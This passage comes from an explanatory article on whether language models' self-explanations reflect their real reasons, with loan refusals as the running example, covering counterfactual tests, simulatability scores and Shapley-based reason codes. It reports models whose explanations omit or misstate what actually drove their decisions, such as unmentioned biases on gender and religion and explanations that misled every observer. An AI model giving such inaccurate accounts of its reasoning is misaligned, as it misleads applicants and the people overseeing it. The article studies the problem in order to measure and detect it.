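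Matton and colleagues conclude that the mention of wealth triggered the model's safety training and that its explanations concealed this. The model may well have been right not to answer, but its explanation gave the wrong reason. On other questions, the explanations left out the influence of social bias. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

The same thing happened on questions with no obvious social bias. One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, at 0.32, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A loan applicant who received an explanation like this would not learn the main reason for the decision and would be given one that hardly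 mattered.

### Loan decisions and factors nobody thought to test

These tests can find an omitted influence only if someone thinks to change it. If nobody tests the formality of an applicant's letter, a model that favours formal letters without mentioning it will pass. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having a language model suggest what to test. It reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes features that might affect the decisions. For each feature, it then writes pairs of applications in which the feature is stronger in one and weaker or absent in the other.

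The researchers tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions, using 2,500 synthetic applications for the loans. They looked for features that significantly shifted approvals in one direction but were rarely cited in the reasoning traces. A feature qualified if at most 30% of the responses cited it in the pairs where the decision differed. A mention counted as a citation even if the trace described the feature as irrelevant.

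For loans, five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by about two percentage points, without citing gender. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of those also favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often and members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed. In one pair that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the applicant's debt was an insurmountable concern in one trace, but good credit outweighed the same debt in the other.

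This is the most direct evidence here about explanations given to refused applicants, although the applications were synthetic. The effects are too small for anyone to detect from a single refusal, and even a lender would need many paired applications. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Only 67% of the effects they report have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

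To check their method, researchers gave a model hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain features. The method found 85% of these hidden preferences and correctly excluded all the preferences that the model had stated openly. But it cannot find a feature that the language model fails to suggest. A lender's staff should add their own suggestions, since they know what is in the files.

### Supplying what a rejection says is missing

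A researcher can also start from the reason the model gives. If the model says that certain words determined its answer, it should not be able to reach the same answer without them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this kind of check and found that no type of explanation was reliably best. When the models judged whether a text was positive or negative, counterfactual explanations were more faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redacted versions of the text for Falcon 40B.

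Refusals often cite something missing, such as proof of income. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests such reasons by supplying the missing item. The candidates are answer options in quiz questions, such as films, not people. The model reads a short profile of each option, chooses one, names another that it ruled out, and says what that option's profile lacks. Rastogi then adds a sentence that supplies the missing fact and asks the question again. For comparison, he adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, and he also tries both sentences on an option the model did not mention.

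In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. Adding a sentence about a season of Chilean football made no difference. The added fact does not have to be true, because the test checks only whether supplying the missing information changes the answer.

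Across about 380 questions put to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the missing fact but not the irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the edited option in 25 cases, and the reverse happened in 7. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result remains significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. The difference was in the same direction with three other models (10 against 6) and with six options per question (32 against 15), but neither result was significant after correction.

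The stated reason seems to have influenced the choice, but not often. In more than nine questions out of ten, the missing fact had no effect beyond that of the irrelevant sentence. The study's strongest result is that, with six options, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had ruled out than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned (36 against 9). Almost any change to a close runner-up may be enough to change the decision.

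A lender could use the same design on applicants it has refused. For each file where the model's stated reason is missing proof of income, the lender can add a payslip and run the file again, then run it with an irrelevant document instead. If the payslip reverses more refusals than the irrelevant document does, the missing proof probably mattered. If neither document reverses a refusal, the stated reason could still be correct, because the applicant may have other problems that are enough for a refusal.

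A simpler check is to compare the explanation with the file. In Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific complaints were about facts that the profile did contain. If a refusal letter contains this mistake, the applicant can show the error without access to the model. Rastogi adds that even a successful repair does not show whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The study's small models and quiz questions also differ greatly from a lender's system.

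### Random variation and unnatural edits

A decision can change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. If a model refuses a borderline file 70% of the time, two runs on the identical file will disagree 42% of the time. A tester who ran each version only once would attribute every disagreement to the edit, and would wrongly judge the explanation unfaithful for not mentioning what was edited.

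Researchers can account for random changes in a model's answers by repeating the runs, as Matton and colleagues did, or by setting the model always to choose its most probable next token. Rastogi used that setting and reran 1,264 unedited questions, and no choice changed. Arcuschin and colleagues compared how often decisions flipped in each direction, so that random flips would tend to cancel out. This protects their estimates of bias better than their disclosure rates, because the flips they checked for mentions of religion include some that went against the overall trend. If religion did not cause a flip, a trace that did not mention it may have been accurate.

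Repeating runs does not correct for a model's sensitivity to trivial edits. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, even though nobody would expect an explanation to mention the comma. Testers can make an irrelevant edit of similar size, like Rastogi's control sentence, to see how much change comes from editing the text at all.

An edit can also make the input unnatural, and a model may then refuse to answer or respond to the oddness instead of the intended change. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model look for edits that changed more than intended, and this check removed 42% of the proposed features. Some strange combinations still got through, including an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. In Rastogi's study, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis was limited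 to the third of questions whose relevant and irrelevant sentences were most alike in fluency.

When a researcher removes information, the model may be able to recover it. If the researcher deletes the applicant's postcode but leaves the name of the town, location may seem to have little effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together. A model may also fill the gap from what it learned in training and give the same answer as before. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence against an explanation, since the model attributed its answer to words it did not need.

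The measurements also need checking. Rastogi's first program for reading the answers recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses he could check. These errors would have produced six significant results instead of four if they had not been corrected.

### Omission or brevity

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace may omit a hint only because the trace is short. If so, they argue, the hint should appear when the model generates repeated explanations. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of traces would mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. For hints in tags or in a pattern of black squares, extra traces from these models made little difference.

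They take the contrast between hints as evidence that the professor's opinion was part of the reasoning. But they allowed 16 attempts, and an applicant normally gets one explanation. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 90% of the time, while a single explanation would omit it 87% of the time. Trace length does not clearly explain the omissions. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that traces that failed to disclose a hint were longer than those that disclosed it, but Young's own comparison across 12 models found no consistent relationship.

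Zaman and Srivastava have stronger evidence that a trace can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. They gave models the original question without the hint, along with traces the models had written after seeing the hint. Even traces that did not mention the hint made the hinted answer more probable. The program they used to detect mentions missed 69% of those that human readers found, but two of their other tests gave similar results when limited to traces containing none of the hint's words.

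This is a good reason not to dismiss every such trace as a story added afterwards. But a trace can include a real step in the decision and still not show why a model refused a loan. The applicant's religion might lead the model to write at length about debt, and that passage might lead to the refusal, without the trace mentioning religion.

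## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what the model does next

Another way to judge an explanation is by its simulatability, which is how much it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs. Suppose a language model refuses a credit application and gives low income as the reason. An observer who believes this should expect the model to approve a copy of the application with a much higher income, and to refuse a copy in which only the job title is different. The tester runs both copies to check these predictions.

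Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score, partly because planted hints no longer change the strongest models' answers. They write in an online summary that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A prediction test still works on such models, because any useful model changes its answer when enough of the relevant facts change.

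### Normalized Simulatability Gain

An observer may predict a model well without any explanation, just by knowing its first answer. The score therefore compares two sets of predictions, one made without the explanation and one made with it:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

NSG stands for Normalized Simulatability Gain. For GPT-5.2, observers who saw the original question, the model's answer to it and a related question correctly predicted the model's answer to the related question 72.5% of the time. When they also saw the explanation, they were right 82.05% of the time. The gain is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 35%. A score of 100% would mean observers predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative score means they did better without them.

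Dividing by the possible gain makes it fairer to compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict. It also makes the score unstable when there is little room to improve. If observers are already right 95% of the time, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 20 points to the NSG.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

The result depends on which related inputs the tester chooses. If they are too far from the original, the observer needs information the explanation could not be expected to cover. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. An observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Changing one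 feature at a time can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method on medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

They avoided this by taking both questions in each pair from existing datasets. Six of the datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes in the 1994 US census, and responses to a bank's marketing. In these, the two records in a pair differ in at most two features. The seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, and its pairs differ in how many people of each kind are involved. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs. None of the tasks is a credit decision, although predicting income from a person's job and education comes fairly close.

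Five language models acted as observers and made predictions about 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Explanations improved the average accuracy of these predictions for all 18, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the five observers.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong with explanation |
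|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

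Model size mattered mainly among small models. In the Qwen 3 family, the score rose with every step from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, it doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters to 36.5%, the highest in the study, then stayed about level. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Other studies also disagree about the effect of size. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covers 75 models, found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, while Matton and colleagues found the reverse.

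Random variation in the models' answers lowers the maximum possible score, but it explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice the score with its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the ceiling was 91.0%.

The average NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas.

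For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation shown to the user was more useful to observers than the reasoning trace. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the important factors harder to find.

### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. In their online summary, they call this "egregious unfaithfulness". The rate was about 6% to 9% for the larger models they list and up to 15.1% for the smallest. These figures probably overstate how often an explanation caused the mistake, because the definition also includes cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

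In one clear case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved, again choosing the option that would kill the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have expected it to let the car continue. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

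These failures did not usually involve sensitive characteristics. In the income task, explanations were more often highly misleading when the related record differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer task, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as likely when the records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect difficulty describing relevant factors, not an effort to hide bias. Among the exceptions was an income prediction by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its explanation did not mention race or marital status, yet the prediction changed when those features changed.

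### The observer affects the score

Part of the measured gain comes from observers less often predicting a change in the model's answer when there is none. When the related question left the answer unchanged, Qwen3-32B, acting as an observer, wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate observer, made this mistake 17.2% of the time without the explanation and 11.8% with it. Its overall accuracy rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 for Qwen3-32B. An explanation can therefore raise the score by showing that a small change to the question is unlikely to matter, even if it contains little about how the model decides.

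People may gain less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Persuasive details sometimes led participants to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would classify police officers' work as dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

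This study was small, and the result depended on how the researchers made the related questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when they added background facts to the original question and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. But an applicant is more like these volunteers than like a panel of language models, and a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is bad for someone deciding what to do next.

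Specific explanations can mislead capable observers in particular. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When they renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake only once in 30 attempts. They then trained models to give explanations of this kind, including the edits that would change the behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described edits that often had a different effect from the one they predicted.

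### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

A plausible explanation might help an observer predict what a model does next even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

In all five families, the models' own explanations were more useful than those from other models. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. Five observers then predicted GPT-5.2's answer for a related employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All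 five were right when they used GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when they used Claude's.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge. It is good evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model. However, the replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of the models' own explanations, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge.

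Something other than introspection could also explain the remaining advantage. A model that produces a reasoning trace could copy its reasons from the trace, but the Gemma 3 models have no separate traces to copy from. In the online summary, the researchers suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves in training. A model may also apply the same general views each time. If GPT-5.2 treats recent arrival as a strong sign that someone will leave, that view can shape its first answer, its explanation and its next answer without the model inspecting its own processing.

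The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because each had explained its own answer, which happened to match the other model's, and had not studied that model's decisions. Karvonen and colleagues made a more equal comparison by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of one model's behaviour. Whichever model the examples came from, it was no better than the other at predicting which edits would change its behaviour. This is evidence against a model having a large advantage in predicting itself, but it covers only two small models and yes-or-no predictions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which used the same pair of models on questions with planted hints, did find an advantage, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

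### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also make the prediction itself. A refused applicant might ask what would have got them approved, and the model might answer that an income of $52,000 would have been enough. The tester changes the income in the file to $52,000 and gives the model the file in a new conversation to see whether it approves. In the same conversation, the model might repeat or reverse its refusal to fit what it had already written.

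Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked whether such counterfactual explanations were valid, meaning that the change they described altered the model's decision, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would have done so. To find the smallest change, they used tasks with only two to four features and ran each model on every possible combination. One task, which covered 1,600 possible houses, was to decide whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The others were predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from four medical and personal details.

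When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the decision, the seven models nearly always gave a valid one, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid change every time, but in the house price task it overshot the smallest sufficient change by 42% of the greatest possible distance between two houses. Asked to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Similarly, telling every refused credit applicant to earn a million dollars would probably work, but it wouldn't show them where the cut-off is.

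When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly changed too little. In the income task, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time in any task.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions were stable, and 91.4% of its failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The arithmetic was not too hard either, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. But when they read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, they found no sign that the model tried to predict its own decisions. It often wrote as if the decisions belonged to some other model. Instructing it to predict itself raised the share of valid answers only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

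### Why a later study reached a different conclusion

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to judge whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text to reverse its own judgment. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas the 2025 study had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance.

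The two studies measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of edits that reverse the judgment, which Mayne, Kearns and colleagues call validity. By that measure, the models in the 2025 study were almost perfect when not asked for a small change, but they could not combine validity with minimality.

Kalyvas and colleagues asked models for minimal edits and scored how much of the original text remained. But they did not know the smallest edit that would have worked, and they say their closeness score does not establish it. For example, changing 12 words in a 300-word review leaves 96% of the words in place, even if changing three would have been enough. A model's size had little to do with how close its edits stayed to the original.

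Their tasks also required less self-knowledge. Most readers can reverse the verdict of a review by replacing "terrible" with "great", and would expect almost any model to respond to the change. But nobody can work out from general knowledge whether a particular model's cut-off for a three-bedroom house is 4,000 or 6,000 square feet. A loan decision near the cut-off is more like the house example.

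Kalyvas and colleagues also included models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while the models of known size in the 2025 study had at least 27 billion. Much of the improvement may come as models become large enough to do the task at all. The improvement cannot continue at the same rate, since six doublings in size would add 72 points to a score that cannot exceed 100%.

The researchers also found that larger models more often edited the words that people marked as important. This agreement makes the explanations more plausible, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful. When the researchers told models to identify the key words before editing, the edits matched human judgments better but reversed fewer decisions. *Mind the Gap*, which tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, likewise reports that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgment but still differed from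 the models' actual reasoning.

### Whether an explanation says enough

An explanation is sufficient if the factors it gives are enough to produce the decision. Some explanations consist of words selected from the input. In a standard test of these, described by Shanklin and colleagues, researchers delete the rest of the input and measure how far the model's score for its original answer falls. A small fall means that the selected words were nearly enough by themselves. The test does not work for an explanation written in sentences, because those sentences are not part of the input.

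Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend the idea to all the other inputs that could have the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model gives the same output for those inputs. They prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another, unless it completely determines the output.

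The invented credit model shows why. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused them because of a past delinquency and many recent inquiries. These add 5.5 points, which is below the refusal cut-off of 6. If nearly all the lender's applicants with those two problems are also new borrowers with high utilization, they score 9.5 and are refused, so the explanation seems sufficient. If most have long credit histories instead, they score 5.5 and are approved, so the explanation seems insufficient. Only the other applicants differ between the two cases, while the formula, the applicant and the explanation stay the same.

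A tester therefore has to decide which inputs are possible. Nguyen and colleagues leave this to the model, using a method they call self-consistent sufficiency. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. The researchers then show it the explanation, ask it to write other inputs that would fit, and compare its outputs on these with the original one. If a model cites debt to explain a refusal, writes ten applications that fit this explanation and then approves six of them, its explanation left out something that affected the decision.

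The model supplies the alternatives from its own assumptions, which should favour it. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and neither larger nor more accurate models did much better. The method does not require anyone to guess in advance which factor an explanation has left out. But a high score would not prove that an explanation is informative. A model that explained a refusal by writing only that the application was very weak might then write weak applications, refuse them all, and so score well.

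The size of an edit also affects the result. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to see whether the three factors a model cites as most important are necessary or sufficient for its output. Stronger edits to a factor made it look more necessary. For example, cutting an applicant's income to zero will make income look more important than cutting it by a tenth.

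### A good average and a misled applicant

Mayne, Kang and colleagues warn that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. It subtracts the number of predictions an explanation spoils from the number it corrects. An applicant usually wants to know the effect of one particular change, and the explanation may be wrong about that change even if it is right about most others.

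This can happen even in the invented credit model. Removing one or two of the applicant's four problems gives ten related files, and the model would approve eight of them. The exceptions are the file with only the delinquency removed, which scores 6.5, and the file with only the many inquiries removed, which scores 7.

Suppose an observer with no explanation expects a refusal every time and is right about two of the ten files. The lender then explains that the applicant had too many problems and would have qualified with one fewer. The observer now expects an approval every time and is right about eight. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 75%, about twice the best score in the 18-model study. But the explanation has made the observer wrong about the file in which a wrongly recorded delinquency is removed. An applicant who relies on the explanation and gets that delinquency removed will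 still be refused.

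## Dividing a credit score into reasons

Most credit models produce a score without an explanation, so the lender has to work out the reasons for a refusal. The lender groups the model's features into factors and chooses a reference profile (a real or constructed applicant to compare with the refused one). It then computes an attribution for each factor, ranks the attributions and translates the largest few into standard wording.

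Lenders call the standard phrases reason codes. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US research group FinRegLab, explains that lenders can take them from a list of samples in the US regulations, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", or write their own. The regulations discourage giving more than four, so a lender whose model uses hundreds of features may have to explain its decision in four short phrases. Some reasons do not come from the model. For example, a lender may refuse everyone with a bankruptcy on file, whatever their score.

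### Points lost on a scorecard

On a points scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by subtracting the points the applicant earned for each feature from the points the reference profile would earn. The differences add up exactly to the gap between the two totals, and the features with the largest differences become the reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method works for any model that adds up a separate amount for each feature.

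Even here, the reasons depend on the reference profile. In this invented scorecard, more points are better.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Best possible | Average of people who only just passed | Lost against the best | Lost against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| Utilization | 20 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

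The applicant lost the most points on length of history when compared with a perfect file, but on utilization when compared with people who only just passed, because those people have fairly short histories too. Both calculations are correct. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly compare applicants with a reference that has the best or nearly the best value of every feature, although a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable.

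### Sharing out a joint effect

Subtraction stops working when the effect of one feature depends on another. In the invented credit model, where a higher score means higher risk, a short history and high utilization add 4 points only when both are present. If you start from a file with no problems and make the history short, the score stays the same. If you then raise the utilization, the score rises by 4, so utilization looks responsible for the whole increase. If you make the two changes in the opposite order, the short history looks responsible for all 4 points.

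In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings when each player's value depends on who else is playing. He imagined the players joining in every possible order, and gave each player the average amount by which the total rises when they join. He showed that no other division satisfies a certain set of desirable conditions. Nair and colleagues apply this to refusals by treating the features as players and the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score as the winnings. Each order starts from the reference profile and switches one feature at a time to the applicant's value.

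attribution of feature k = sum over all S of [|S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [score(S and k) − score(S)]

Here K is the number of features, S is any set of features that does not include k, and |S| is the number of features in it. Score(S) is the score of a mixed file, which has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference profile's values for the rest. The exclamation mark means a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. With four features, it is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three of the others, and 1/12 for any other S.

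This version of the Shapley value is called baseline Shapley. It needs only the scores of the mixed files. There are 16 of these for four features and about a million for 20, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, usually requires more computation because it fills in the missing features by averaging over many people in the data instead of taking them from one reference profile.

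The applicant in the invented model has all four problems and scores 9.5, which is 9.5 points above a reference profile that has none. The four problems can be added to the reference profile in 24 possible orders. Utilization adds 4 points in the half where it comes after history and nothing in the other half, so its attribution is the average, 2. History also gets 2, by the same reasoning. Delinquency adds 3 points in every order and inquiries add 2.5, so the four attributions sum to the full 9.5. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list the delinquency and the inquiries.

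Shanklin and colleagues use this example to question whether lenders should divide joint effects when choosing reasons. Correcting either the history or the utilization alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either problem on the notice. If the utilization figure in the file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The problems on the notice are also the two that the applicant could correct individually and still be refused, as the earlier calculation showed.

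Ranking features by the effect of removing each one can also mislead when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Suppose the model added 4 points if the history was short, the utilization was high, or both. For an applicant with both problems, removing one would change nothing, because the other would still add the 4 points. The ranking would attribute none of those points to either problem, whereas the Shapley value would attribute 2 to each.

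Shanklin and colleagues conclude that US rules do not specify how to count joint effects. A lender that uses Shapley values assumes that the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and it must justify that assumption. Splitting joint effects evenly is a reasonable way to account for the gap, but it is less obviously a good way to choose which reasons to give an applicant.

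### Choosing the reference profile

The choice of reference profile can completely change the list of reasons. The table shows attributions for the same refused applicant against four profiles that the lender would approve.

| Problems in the reference profile | Its score | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
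| Many inquiries | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Delinquency, then a tie between history and utilization |
| Short history | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilization, delinquency |
| Short history, delinquency, many inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Utilization only |

Every row uses the same model and applicant. If the reference profile also has many inquiries, inquiries cannot explain the gap, so their attribution falls to 0. If it has a short history instead, utilization gets all 4 points of the joint effect and moves to the top of the list.

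*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes averaging the attributions over several approved profiles so that the lender doesn't rely on just one. The lender then has to choose how much weight each profile gets. If it averages over the profile with no problems and the one with many inquiries, inquiries stay among the top two reasons only if the first profile gets more than 80% of the weight. The paper cautions that attributions can add up exactly to the gap even if the reference is inappropriate.

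Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they think the comparison should be with what approval required. One of the two example methods in the official commentary on the US rules compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the line is less useful for that.

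An example in Nair and colleagues' paper shows how much the distance can matter. Their simulated lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, while the reference profile had 1.6%. In log-odds, the applicant was 0.22 above the cut-off and 3.24 above the reference profile, and the attributions divide up the larger gap. About 93% of that gap lies between the cut-off and the reference profile, where the lender would approve any applicant.

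A close reference has drawbacks too. In the invented model, the approved profile that scores 5.5 leaves utilization as the only reason. An equally close profile, with high utilization instead of a short history, would leave history as the only reason. Nair and colleagues add that the approval line is an estimate, and that a lender may find it hard to explain to customers why each was compared with a different profile. US lenders do not have to use a close reference, because the other example method in the commentary compares applicants with the average of all applicants.

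### Grouping similar features

Credit files contain many features that measure nearly the same thing. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features, including three for late payments and two for inquiries. The network predicted an 85.8% probability of default for one refused applicant. The largest attributions were for accounts 30 days late (31.3% of the gap), the amount past due (28.9%), the age of the first credit account (26.5%) and accounts 60 days late (16.6%). If a notice had listed these four as the reasons for refusal, three would have been about late payments.

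Treated as one factor, the three late-payment features accounted for 75.7% of the gap, and the age of the first account accounted for 30.2%. These shares total more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour. Grouping the features leaves room in the notice for other reasons.

Grouping also avoids having to score some impossible files. To compute a separate attribution for each late-payment feature, the software has to score mixed files, such as one with two accounts 60 days late but none 30 days late. No real customer has a file like that, so the model was not trained on any and its score is unreliable.

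The lender has to group features into factors before it computes the attributions, because a factor's attribution is not always the sum of its features' attributions, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out. Suppose a model adds 6 points only when three problems occur together. If the lender treats each problem as a separate factor, each gets 2 points. If it combines two of them, the 6 points are split equally between two factors, so the combined factor gets 3 instead of 4. A factor can also be too broad to be informative. If the largest one is revolving credit, the applicant doesn't know whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or high utilization.

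No attribution method can produce sensible reasons from a model that doesn't behave sensibly. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model's predicted risk should never fall when, for example, the number of late payments rises. They also object to models whose scores change in jumps, such as decision trees, because two almost identical applicants on either side of a jump can get different decisions that no lender could justify to them. But requiring risk to move in only one direction as a factor increases can be too simple. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that very high incomes may go with irregular earnings, which can lower the chance of repayment.

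### Three measures of faithfulness that conflict

A lender might hope to settle these choices by testing which list of reasons is the most faithful. But researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three common measures can conflict:

infidelity = average of (change in score predicted from the attributions − actual change)²

sufficiency = score of the whole file − score with only the listed features kept

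comprehensiveness = score of the whole file − score with the listed features removed

Infidelity measures the error in using the attributions to predict what happens when features change, so lower is better. Sufficiency is the test described earlier, and lower is also better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the decision depends on the listed features, so higher is better.

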